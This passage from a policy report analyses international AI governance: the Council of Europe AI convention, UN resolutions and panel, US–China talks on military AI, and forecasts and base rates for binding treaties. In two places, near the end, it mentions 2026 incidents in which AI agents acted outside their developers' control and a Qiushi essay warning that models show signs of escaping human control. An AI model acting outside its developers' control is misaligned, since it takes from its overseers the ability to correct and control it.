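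The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, negotiated the only binding treaty devoted to AI. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) describes the treaty's history, drawing partly on interviews with people involved. The Council's ministers named AI a priority in July 2019, and an advisory committee recommended a binding convention in December 2020. Negotiations formally began in spring 2022.

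The talks then stalled for a year, partly because European Commission officials slowed them until EU governments gave the Commission a mandate in November 2022. The EU was still writing its own AI Act and did not want a treaty that conflicted with it. Serious bargaining started in the spring of 2023, the Council of Europe adopted the text in May 2024, and the convention opened for signature that September. The whole negotiation took about two years, but most of the work took about one, a pace similar to that of the landmine and cluster munitions treaties.

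As with those treaties, the participants broadly agreed from the start. Russia had left the Council in 2022, and China took no part. The United States attended as an observer, and along with the Commission it dominated the talks. Hoxtell reports that American officials saw the treaty partly as a tool in their rivalry with China.

The negotiators also accepted weaker terms to attract more signatories. The United States, with support from Britain, Canada and Japan, wanted the treaty to cover only governments' use of AI, because Congress had not decided how to regulate companies. European governments conceded much of this. The concession mattered less to them because the AI Act would bind companies in the EU anyway. Campaign groups such as Access Now warned that the result would be little more than a statement of principles.

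Under the compromise in Article 3, parties must apply the convention to public authorities but may address the same risks from private companies through other measures. They need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover matters of national defence. Like the UN cybercrime convention, it is therefore not an arms control agreement, and counting it as a success for limits on military AI would be a mistake.

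The United States, Britain and the EU signed the convention on the day it opened for signature. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe. At the end of 2025, fifteen months after it opened, it had not reached that number. Such a delay is not unusual for a treaty, but the United States looks unlikely to ratify it under a president who opposes strong regulation of AI.

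### The United Nations

Interest in AI at the UN has grown very fast, but agreement has not grown with it. According to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026), the president of the General Assembly counted 128 delegations that raised AI in the annual debate of September 2026, up from five in 2022.

In 2024 the UN General Assembly passed two resolutions on AI by consensus. The American resolution, passed in March, called on countries to protect human rights and personal data and to monitor AI for risks. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence* reports that it also described governance as "an evolving area" that needed more discussion. The Chinese resolution, passed in July with US support, addressed the gap in access to AI between rich and poor countries. Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*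 notes that both resolutions covered only civilian uses.

That September, a UN agreement on digital policy called for a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on governing it. The General Assembly set up both by resolution in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The resolution passed without a vote because the panel assesses evidence and makes no rules.

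Choosing the 40 panel members was more contentious. The United States requested a recorded vote in February 2026 and argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. The list passed by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained (Particle News, *UN General Assembly appoints 40-member scientific panel on AI after recorded vote*). Ukraine objected to a Russian member (WTOP, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Two of the members are Chinese.

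In November 2026 a Russian draft resolution on AI governance divided the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions. It passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The figures come from the UN's press release *Second Committee Approves 13 Resolutions*, dated 25 November, which EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) summarises. (Russian state television had the result by 6.31 a.m. Moscow time that day, so in New York the vote took place on the 24th.)

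The draft affirms the UN's role in discussing non-military AI for development and supports the panel and the dialogue. Russia's deputy UN ambassador said AI should not be the monopoly of chosen states or companies (Aleshin, 2026, *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*). The United States objected that the text favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the text was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had started. Canada said its objections were mainly procedural.

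The count is therefore a poor measure of how many countries want rules for AI. The 57 opponents include the EU, which has some of the strictest AI law in the world, while the resolution's sponsor, Russia, had just blocked negotiations on autonomous weapons. The vote does show that governments that agreed on general texts in 2024 now disagree about who should lead the discussion, even on a non-binding resolution about civilian AI.

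### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have dealt with AI more directly in bilateral talks. In November 2023 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start the talks, and officials met in Geneva the following May. On 16 November 2024 the two presidents affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. This commitment was new only for China, since the United States, Britain and France had already made it in 2022.

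The promise was probably easy to make, because no leader wants to hand this decision to a machine. It's also impossible to check without access to nuclear command systems, which either country is very unlikely to give the other. The statement doesn't rule out AI in the systems that warn of an attack or advise a president, where an error could be just as dangerous. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on those wider risks (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*), but Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations.

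Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. On September 20, ahead of the summit in Washington, American and Chinese economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns (eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026)). By the end of that week, the governments had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

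They announced this in parallel statements that differ slightly. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese statement, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it AI throughout. The difference is trivial in itself, but it is a reason to be cautious about inferring much from one government's account of a deal.

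Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, and by mid-November neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on the subject for the United States, said in a speech on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. In September, Trump had been reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead (both reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

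Trump's tone had softened by the Shenzhen summit of 19 November. He said afterwards that he and Xi favoured at least minimum safeguards but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

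Bessent described a more specific agreement the next day. In a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he gives two versions: that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second is far narrower, since it would allow a drone to choose its own targets once a person had ordered the operation. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Until they publish a text, forecasters should treat it as a report of a conversation.

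Chinese officials and state media speak about the danger more openly. Xi said in Washington that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). China Economic Net's commentary *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) urged the two countries to use the dialogue to agree on limits to AI's use, keeping systems controllable and handling sudden failures. In November, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, went further, warning that leading models already show signs of escaping human control and that runaway improvement could threaten humanity's survival.

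That makes it harder to argue that China doesn't take the risk seriously. It's weaker evidence that China would accept limits on its own models, because it can warn about a danger without giving anything up, and doing so may help it present itself as the responsible power.

The two governments also disagree about chips. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. It had also signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. The Chinese foreign ministry responded that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles in AI (Zeng, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). Bessent says America's lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Washington thus treats its lead as part of safety, while Beijing sees the controls that protect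 that lead as an obstacle to cooperation. The two governments would have to settle this dispute to agree on a limit on training, but not to set up a hotline. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Durations and results

Several of these texts have no clear first proposal, so the table shows which interval it measures.

| Text | Time taken | Legal force | United States and China |
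|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 5 months from the summit's announcement | None | Both joined |
| US declaration on military AI | 9 months from first version to relaunch | None | China stayed out |
| Council of Europe convention | 3 years 5 months from proposal; about 2 years from mandate | Binding, but not in force at the end of 2025 | The United States signed; China took no part |
| UN panel and dialogue | 11 months from mandate | Creates bodies, not rules | Both let it pass; the United States later opposed the list of members |
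| Statement on nuclear weapons | 1 year from the agreement to hold talks | None | Both joined |
| US–China incident channel | Under a week from the talks of 20 September | None | Both joined |

The last figure is a minimum, because officials had probably already discussed the channel in private. Both governments' statements refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests the dialogue had started earlier.

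All of these texts have been adopted, which is the first of the five tests. None had passed the second test by the end of 2025, and none provides for independent inspection. The behaviour test hardly applies, because most of the texts set no specific rules that a government could be caught breaking.

Governments have agreed on general principles, expert panels and channels of communication within months. Governments that mostly agreed with one another took about two years to conclude a binding treaty, after exempting defence and loosening the rules for companies. No group of states has adopted a binding limit on military AI, a cap on the compute used in training, or a system for checking another country's models. There is no public sign that the United States and China have begun to negotiate any of these.

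As with the short trade framework agreements that Konken and Lee studied, the speed of the AI declarations is a poor guide to how long a binding limit would take.

### From voluntary texts to binding ones

Supporters of voluntary texts often present them as a first step towards law, and the Council of Europe's convention is some evidence for this view. The Council's advisory committee surveyed existing voluntary guidelines before recommending a treaty. The convention's definition of an AI system closely follows that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that adopted voluntary AI principles in 2019. Hoxtell also considers such principles a useful foundation for later rules.

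But the voluntary texts influenced the treaty's wording more than governments' reasons for wanting it. European governments wanted a treaty because they were already writing binding law at home and hoped to spread its approach abroad. Neither the United States nor China has a comparable law that limits its own armed forces' use of AI.

The older record offers five cases in which states first adopted a non-binding text on a new weapon or method of war:

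| Non-binding text | Binding treaty with a similar limit |
|---|---|
| Bombing of civilians, 1938 | Not until 1977, after the Second World War |
| Weapons of mass destruction in orbit, 1963 | Yes, approved in 1966 |
| Cyber operations, 2015 | None after 11 years |
| Principles on autonomous weapons, 2019 | None after 7 years |
| Destructive anti-satellite tests, 2022 | None after 4 years |

Only the resolution on space led quickly to a treaty. Both superpowers had already accepted its limit, so the treaty turned an existing agreement into law. A promise about AI and nuclear weapons seems most likely to become law the same way. However, neither side could verify that promise from a distance, as the United States could by tracking objects in orbit.

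One in five is a rough figure, and the three recent texts may still lead to treaties. The count may also miss voluntary steps that historians remember only as part of a treaty's origins. Still, it gives little reason to expect a declaration to become law merely because time passes. Support can also shrink, as it did for REAIM, where about 60 countries backed the first text and 35 backed the third.

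## Forecasts of AI agreements

Voluntary texts on AI rarely become law on their own, so forecasters of a binding agreement must estimate whether governments will negotiate one and how long that will take. In 2023, Oliver Guest of the research group Rethink Priorities tried to estimate both. Most later forecasts come from forecasting websites and surveys, which give a probability but little of the reasoning behind it.

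### Guest's forecast of 2023

Guest considered an agreement in which the United States, its allies and China would restrict the training of potentially dangerous AI models and accept intrusive checks. He thought it had no chance until leaders, and probably the public, in the United States or China became worried enough about extreme risks to make drastic measures possible, though not certain.

To estimate how long the talks would last, he averaged five reference classes:

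| Reference class | Interval measured | Mean (years) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agreements with the Soviet Union or Russia on strategic nuclear arms | Start of formal talks to signature | 3.4 | 10% |
| First agreements on the main categories of nuclear weapons | Start of formal talks to signature | 3.9 | 20% |
| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer countries | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to entry into force | 9.4 | 20% |
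| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | First written proposal to signature | 2.9 | 20% |
| Those of the multilateral agreements that concerned security and that a great power proposed | First written proposal to signature | 3.2 | 30% |

The weighted average is

0.1 × 3.4 + 0.2 × 3.9 + 0.2 × 9.4 + 0.2 × 2.9 + 0.3 × 3.2 = 4.5 years

The inspection agreements contribute 1.9 of those years. Excluding them and scaling the other weights up to 100 per cent lowers the average to 3.3 years. They could arguably be left out because their interval includes the wait for entry into force. But they are the only class made up entirely of agreements that let inspectors into civilian plants, which is close to what an AI agreement would require.

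The averages for multilateral agreements come from Simonelli's data, which include only agreements that governments completed. This is partly why the averages are shorter than the nine-year median from proposal in the wider sample of 23 attempts.

Guest then shortened the estimate to four years, with a 90 per cent range of two to eight, because he expected frightened leaders to hurry. He counted from the moment of alarm and expected talks to start within months of it. He also thought governments might stall while they learned which safety measures worked.

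His other main estimate was a 40 per cent chance that the United States and China would negotiate seriously. He multiplied a 60 per cent chance that the United States and its allies would agree on what to seek from China by a 70 per cent chance that talks with China would then begin, and rounded the result from 42 per cent. The estimate applies only if leaders and the public in both countries are already alarmed and advocates are pushing hard for an agreement.

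Guest's 40 per cent estimate does not account for the chance that the talks fail, and the four-year estimate assumes that they succeed. Guest searched for data on how often proposed agreements are concluded, found none, and was more than 90 per cent confident that nobody had published a good dataset. Konken and Lee found that between a third and a half of trade and investment talks fail. Using those rates as a rough substitute would reduce Guest's 40 per cent to a 20 to 27 per cent chance of a completed agreement at any date, still assuming that leaders are alarmed.

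### Why an average is not enough

A forecast with a deadline depends on how durations are spread around their average. If an agreement has the same chance of arriving in every year, the probability that it arrives within t years is

1 − e^(−t/m)

where m is the mean. With a mean of 4.5 years, that gives 36 per cent within two years. A lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve, allows for few very short negotiations and some very long ones. In Guest's combined data, 90 per cent of durations fell between 2.1 and 9.4 years. A lognormal curve fitted to that range gives very different results for early deadlines:

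| Agreement within | Constant yearly chance | Lognormal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20% | Under 0.1% |
| 2 years | 36% | 4% |
| 4 years | 59% | 41% |
| 8 years | 83% | 90% |

The curves describe different obstacles. When one government refuses to agree, an agreement may have to wait for a change of leader or policy, which can happen in any year. When governments agree on the aim but still have to write inspection rules, a deal in the first year is very unlikely. A verified limit on AI training would probably face both obstacles, one after the other. A promise with no inspections would face only the first. For example, the United States and China settled their 2015 promise on commercial hacking in about two weeks.

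### Newer forecasts

Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from volunteers, has two very similar questions about a treaty "that controls or monitors AI development". The first, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, is about whether the United States and China will sign one. The second, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), is about whether they will be party to one, which usually also requires ratification. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* has a slightly later forecast for the same question.

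Other questions cover different outcomes. A more recent Metaculus question covers any US–China agreement to limit the most capable ("frontier") AI models. Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety* requires at least three G7 members to take part. Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal* (2021) concerns autonomous weapons. Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* is a small prediction market on whether development of the most advanced general-purpose AI will be halted, with serious enforcement.

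| Outcome | Forecast made | Forecasters | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and China sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | January 2025 | 19 | 35% by 2030; 59% by 2035 |
| US and China are party to such a treaty | July 2025 | Not given | 19% by 2030; 30% by 2035 |
| US and China are party to such a treaty | August 2025 | 22 | 16% by 2030; 25% by 2035 |
| US signs a treaty prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons | October 2025 | 48 | 5% before 2031 |
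| International moratorium on frontier AGI development | March 2026 | Few | 23% by the end of 2033 |
| "US and China reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development" | June 2026 | 144 | 9% before 2029 |
| New AI safety organisation with at least three G7 members | July 2026 | 86 | 35% before 2029 |

The drop from 35 to 19 per cent has several possible causes. Joining a treaty takes longer than signing it, President Trump returned to office between the two forecasts, and with 19 forecasters a few people can shift the result. Politics is probably part of the explanation, because the forecast that the United States would sign a ban on autonomous weapons also fell, from 11 per cent in December 2024 to 5 per cent ten months later, although its wording had not changed.

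The forecasts of 9 per cent for a US–China agreement and 23 per cent for a moratorium both imply a probability of between 3 and 4 per cent a year. But an enforced moratorium is much harder to get than an agreement to limit AI, which might be voluntary, so the two forecasts are hard to reconcile. The Metaculus forecast deserves more weight because more people contributed to it.

Forecasters think governments are more likely to act alone than by agreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey run in May and June, the median expert and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) both gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended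 foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count as such a restriction, because the models were already public, but it shows how quickly one government can act without a treaty.

The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed its members and partner organisations between 30 April and 16 June 2026 and received 362 responses. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report that more than 80 per cent expected little coherence in AI governance by 2035. On a scale where 100 meant common rules with enforcement, the median answer was 29. Respondents most often said that a binding multilateral agreement would most likely grow out of one between the United States and China. The survey had no question about the probability of such an agreement, but Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future*, call it a "dim prospect".

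Their summary also overstates one result. It describes a serious accident as the "most likely trigger for change" according to more than 70 per cent of respondents. The full results show only that more than 70 per cent thought an accident, or a binding treaty, would make governance more coherent. This result does not measure how likely either event is. In addition, 84 per cent of respondents were based in North America, so the survey is a poor guide to what China would accept.

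### What an AI treaty would contain

Forecasters can judge a proposal more precisely once someone has drafted it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is the most detailed draft so far. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building AI far more capable than people. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but people could keep using today's AI applications. The draft relies heavily on verification because the members would not trust one another.

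A forecast for that draft covers several agreements, since governments could accept a cap on training and reject limits on research. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has suggested a milder target, with some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". Brookings, a Washington think tank, cautions that even this would turn a dialogue about reducing risk into something like an arms control negotiation. Metaculus might count McGuire's version as an agreement to limit frontier AI, though it would fall far short of what Scher and colleagues want.

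The terms for ending an agreement affect its chances too. Finke found that none of the arms control and environmental treaties in his survey specified when its goal would be met and the whole treaty would lapse. He recommends a cap for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for raising it. A member could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, less than about 70 per cent of the 86 agreements in an earlier study required. An easy exit should make governments more willing to join, but it would also let a rival leave and start a forbidden training run within months.

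### Four estimates

The estimates in the table are this report's own. They are based on the record of past attempts, adjusted for the present situation. The ranges come from trying other reasonable values for the more doubtful steps, so they are not statistical confidence intervals. "Adopted" means that states have agreed on the final text, even if it is not yet in force.

| Outcome | Estimate | Range |
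|---|---|---|
| States adopt a binding CCW protocol on autonomous weapons by the end of 2028 | 3% | 1–7% |
| States adopt a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW by the end of 2030 | 20% | 10–40% |
| The United States and China issue a new non-binding statement limiting some use of AI by the end of 2028 | 55% | 30–75% |
| States, including the United States and China, adopt a verified, binding limit on training the most capable models by the end of 2030 | 3% | 1–12% |

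**A CCW protocol.** The wider sample contains eight limits that states first proposed in 1979 or later. Together they spent about 190 years without a binding text, and two became binding in that time. That is a rate of roughly 1 per cent a year, which implies about a 2 per cent chance of a protocol by the end of 2028.

A step-by-step calculation gives a similar figure. Russia and the United States would both have to stop opposing a protocol. In four earlier cases a superpower stopped blocking a text: the Soviet Union on weapons in space (after about six years), biological weapons (two) and intermediate-range missiles (seven), and the United States on blinding lasers (one). The United States still objects to the verification protocol for biological weapons after 25 years and to the Russian and Chinese draft on space weapons after 18. Four reversals in a combined 59 years of obstruction is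 about 7 per cent a year, or 13 per cent over two years.

The chance that Russia and the United States both change their positions would be 13 per cent if they always moved together and under 2 per cent if they decided independently. An estimate of 5 per cent assumes that their decisions are partly linked. Delegates would also have to finish negotiating in time. Of four CCW negotiations with a mandate, those on blinding lasers and explosive remnants took less than two years, the one on stricter mine rules took longer, and the one on cluster munitions failed. Two in four gives a 50 per cent chance with Laplace's correction. Multiplying 5 per cent by 50 per cent gives 2.5 per cent, rounded to 3 per cent in the table.

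**A treaty outside the CCW.** Supporters of a ban left the CCW within months of its failures on landmines in 1996 and cluster munitions in 2006. They stayed after the 2021 conference blocked progress on incendiary and autonomous weapons. Fortune (2021) reported a call for the 60 or so countries that favoured a ban on autonomous weapons to start a parallel process, but five years later they had not done so. Two departures in four deadlocks again gives 50 per cent, but 30 per cent is more realistic this time because hesitant governments can wait for the new mandate to run out in 2028.

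Once such talks start, they usually succeed. The treaties banning landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons were all adopted within 15 months of a decision to negotiate. With Laplace's correction, three successes in three attempts give an 80 per cent chance of success. A late start could leave less time before 2030, so 70 per cent is a safer estimate. Multiplying this by the 30 per cent chance that talks start gives a 21 per cent chance that a treaty is adopted before 2030. This is compatible with the much lower Metaculus forecast for an American signature, because the United States would probably not join.

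A US–China statement would count only if both governments published the same limit on some use of AI after 5 December 2026. The understanding that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described in November does not yet meet this standard, but it would if both governments published it.

Since November 2023, when the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI, they have issued one clear limit, the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. A rate of one limit every three years implies about a 50 per cent chance of another by the end of 2028. Also counting Bessent's account would raise the figure to almost 75 per cent. Starting from the 2015 hacking promise, and counting only that promise and the nuclear statement, would lower it to about 30 per cent.

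The estimate is slightly above the middle figure because the leaders now meet often and have an unfinished understanding to build on. Bessent ranked that understanding among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). This gives the White House a reason to put it in writing. But the two governments would have to settle which of Bessent's two versions to publish, and the dispute over chips could end the talks.

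**A verified limit on training.** Of the eight proposals since 1979, only the one on intermediate-range missiles led to a verified treaty. That is about half a per cent a year, or 2 per cent by the end of 2030. Guest's method gives a second estimate:

1. There is a 50 per cent chance that leaders become alarmed enough by the end of 2028. This is a judgement with little data behind it.
2. If they do, there is a 40 per cent chance of serious negotiations, as Guest estimated.
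3. If they negotiate, there is a 60 per cent chance of eventual success, based on trade and investment talks.
4. If they eventually succeed, there is a 27 per cent chance that they finish by the end of 2030. This comes from a lognormal curve fitted to Guest's range of two to eight years, with the alarm equally likely to begin at any time before 2029.

These multiply to 3 per cent. The Metaculus forecasts are higher partly because their criteria are easier to meet. A treaty that only monitored AI development would meet one forecast's criteria, and a limit without inspections might meet another's.

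### Would alarm change the estimates?

Guest wrote before the incidents of 2026 in which AI agents acted outside their developers' control. Center for American Progress (2026), a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that these incidents make US–China talks urgent and sees signs of an opportunity for them. Some of the evidence fits Guest's description of alarm. The American suspension of foreign access to two models was drastic, and an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal warned of a threat to human survival.

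But neither government has offered to limit its own most capable models if the other does the same. The incidents seem to have made leaders willing to talk and to act at home, but not to accept a rival's inspectors.

The table shows how much the estimate for a training limit depends on the degree of alarm and on how fast talks move.

| Assumption | Probability by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| 50% chance of alarm by the end of 2028; Guest's timing | 3% |
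| Leaders already alarmed; Guest's timing | 12% |
| 50% chance of alarm by the end of 2028; successful talks always finish in time | 12% |
| Leaders already alarmed; successful talks always finish in time | 24% |

Even in the most favourable combination, failure is about three times as likely as success. Guest's 40 per cent lowers the estimate in every row, so someone who thinks that real alarm would make serious talks almost certain should give success a higher probability. Guest based the figure on his own judgement because he found no suitable reference class.

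A major disaster would be the clearest trigger for alarm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031, which implies a probability of about 16 per cent by that year. The 50 per cent chance of alarm therefore depends on the assumption that smaller incidents or a sudden advance in AI could also be enough. The experts answered before the summer of 2026 and might give higher figures now.

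Alarm about uncontrolled models would do less to bring about a treaty on autonomous weapons. Russia opposes that treaty because it wants to keep weapons it finds useful, and an AI agent breaking into a company's computers does not make Russia more willing to give them up.

### Agreements after crises

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the best-known case of fear speeding up arms control. Finke notes that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at at least one in three. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and, with Britain, signed the partial nuclear test ban that August, less than ten months after the crisis. The final talks, in Moscow, took under two weeks.

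The test ban came soon after the crisis but nine years after the first proposal. The three governments had been negotiating since 1958 and had failed to agree on how many inspections each side would allow to check for secret underground tests. In 1963 they settled for banning the tests they could detect from a distance. The crisis seems to have made them willing to accept a smaller agreement, but the Soviet Union still did not accept the inspections it had refused.

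Other alarming events had mixed results:

| Event | What governments attempted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombing of Hiroshima, August 1945 | International control of atomic energy | No agreement |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline and test ban | Both within ten months |
| Chernobyl nuclear accident, April 1986 | Duties to report accidents and offer help | Two conventions within five months |
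| Cluster munitions in Lebanon, summer 2006 | A ban | Treaty in under two years, without the leading powers |
| Discovery of Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programmes, around 1990 | Inspections | No agreement |

These well-known cases are not a representative sample, partly because people forget crises that led to nothing. Still, the quick agreements between rivals covered information or acts that others could see from outside. The two attempts to put dangerous technology under international inspection failed, even though one followed one of the most frightening demonstrations of a weapon in history.

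The US–China talks have followed the same path so far. Besides the channel for AI incidents, the two governments agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, ABC News reported. Another shock could plausibly produce more agreements like these within a year, and perhaps a shared promise to keep AI out of certain decisions. Such a shock would therefore raise the estimate for a new statement more than the estimate for a verified limit. A cap on the number of very large data centres is a possible exception, because satellites could check much of it.

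### AI progress during the talks

If negotiations began now and took the four years Guest expected, they would end in late 2030. By then, at the rate of improvement Lamberth and Scharre cite for image recognition, a developer would need about a fortieth as much compute to get the same result. A compute cap that looked strict when delegates proposed it might permit dangerous models by the time they signed, so they would need a way to lower it without restarting the talks.

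Rapid progress could make an agreement more or less likely. It would frighten some leaders and make drastic limits easier to defend at home. It would also make a lead more valuable, so the country ahead would have more to lose by stopping. If both governments expected one of them to gain a decisive advantage within two years, a treaty expected in four years would be of little use to either. Guest recognised this problem but did not estimate how often an agreement would come too late.

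Governments could respond by seeking a more limited agreement, such as a two-year cap on the largest training runs while their experts worked out permanent inspections. Bearce and colleagues' findings suggest that a fixed term might halve the length of the talks. If it did, Guest's figure of four years would fall to two, and the chance of finishing by the end of 2030 would rise from 27 to about 80 per cent. The estimated chance of a verified limit would then be about 10 per cent, near the top of its range, provided that the temporary cap included some right to check compliance.
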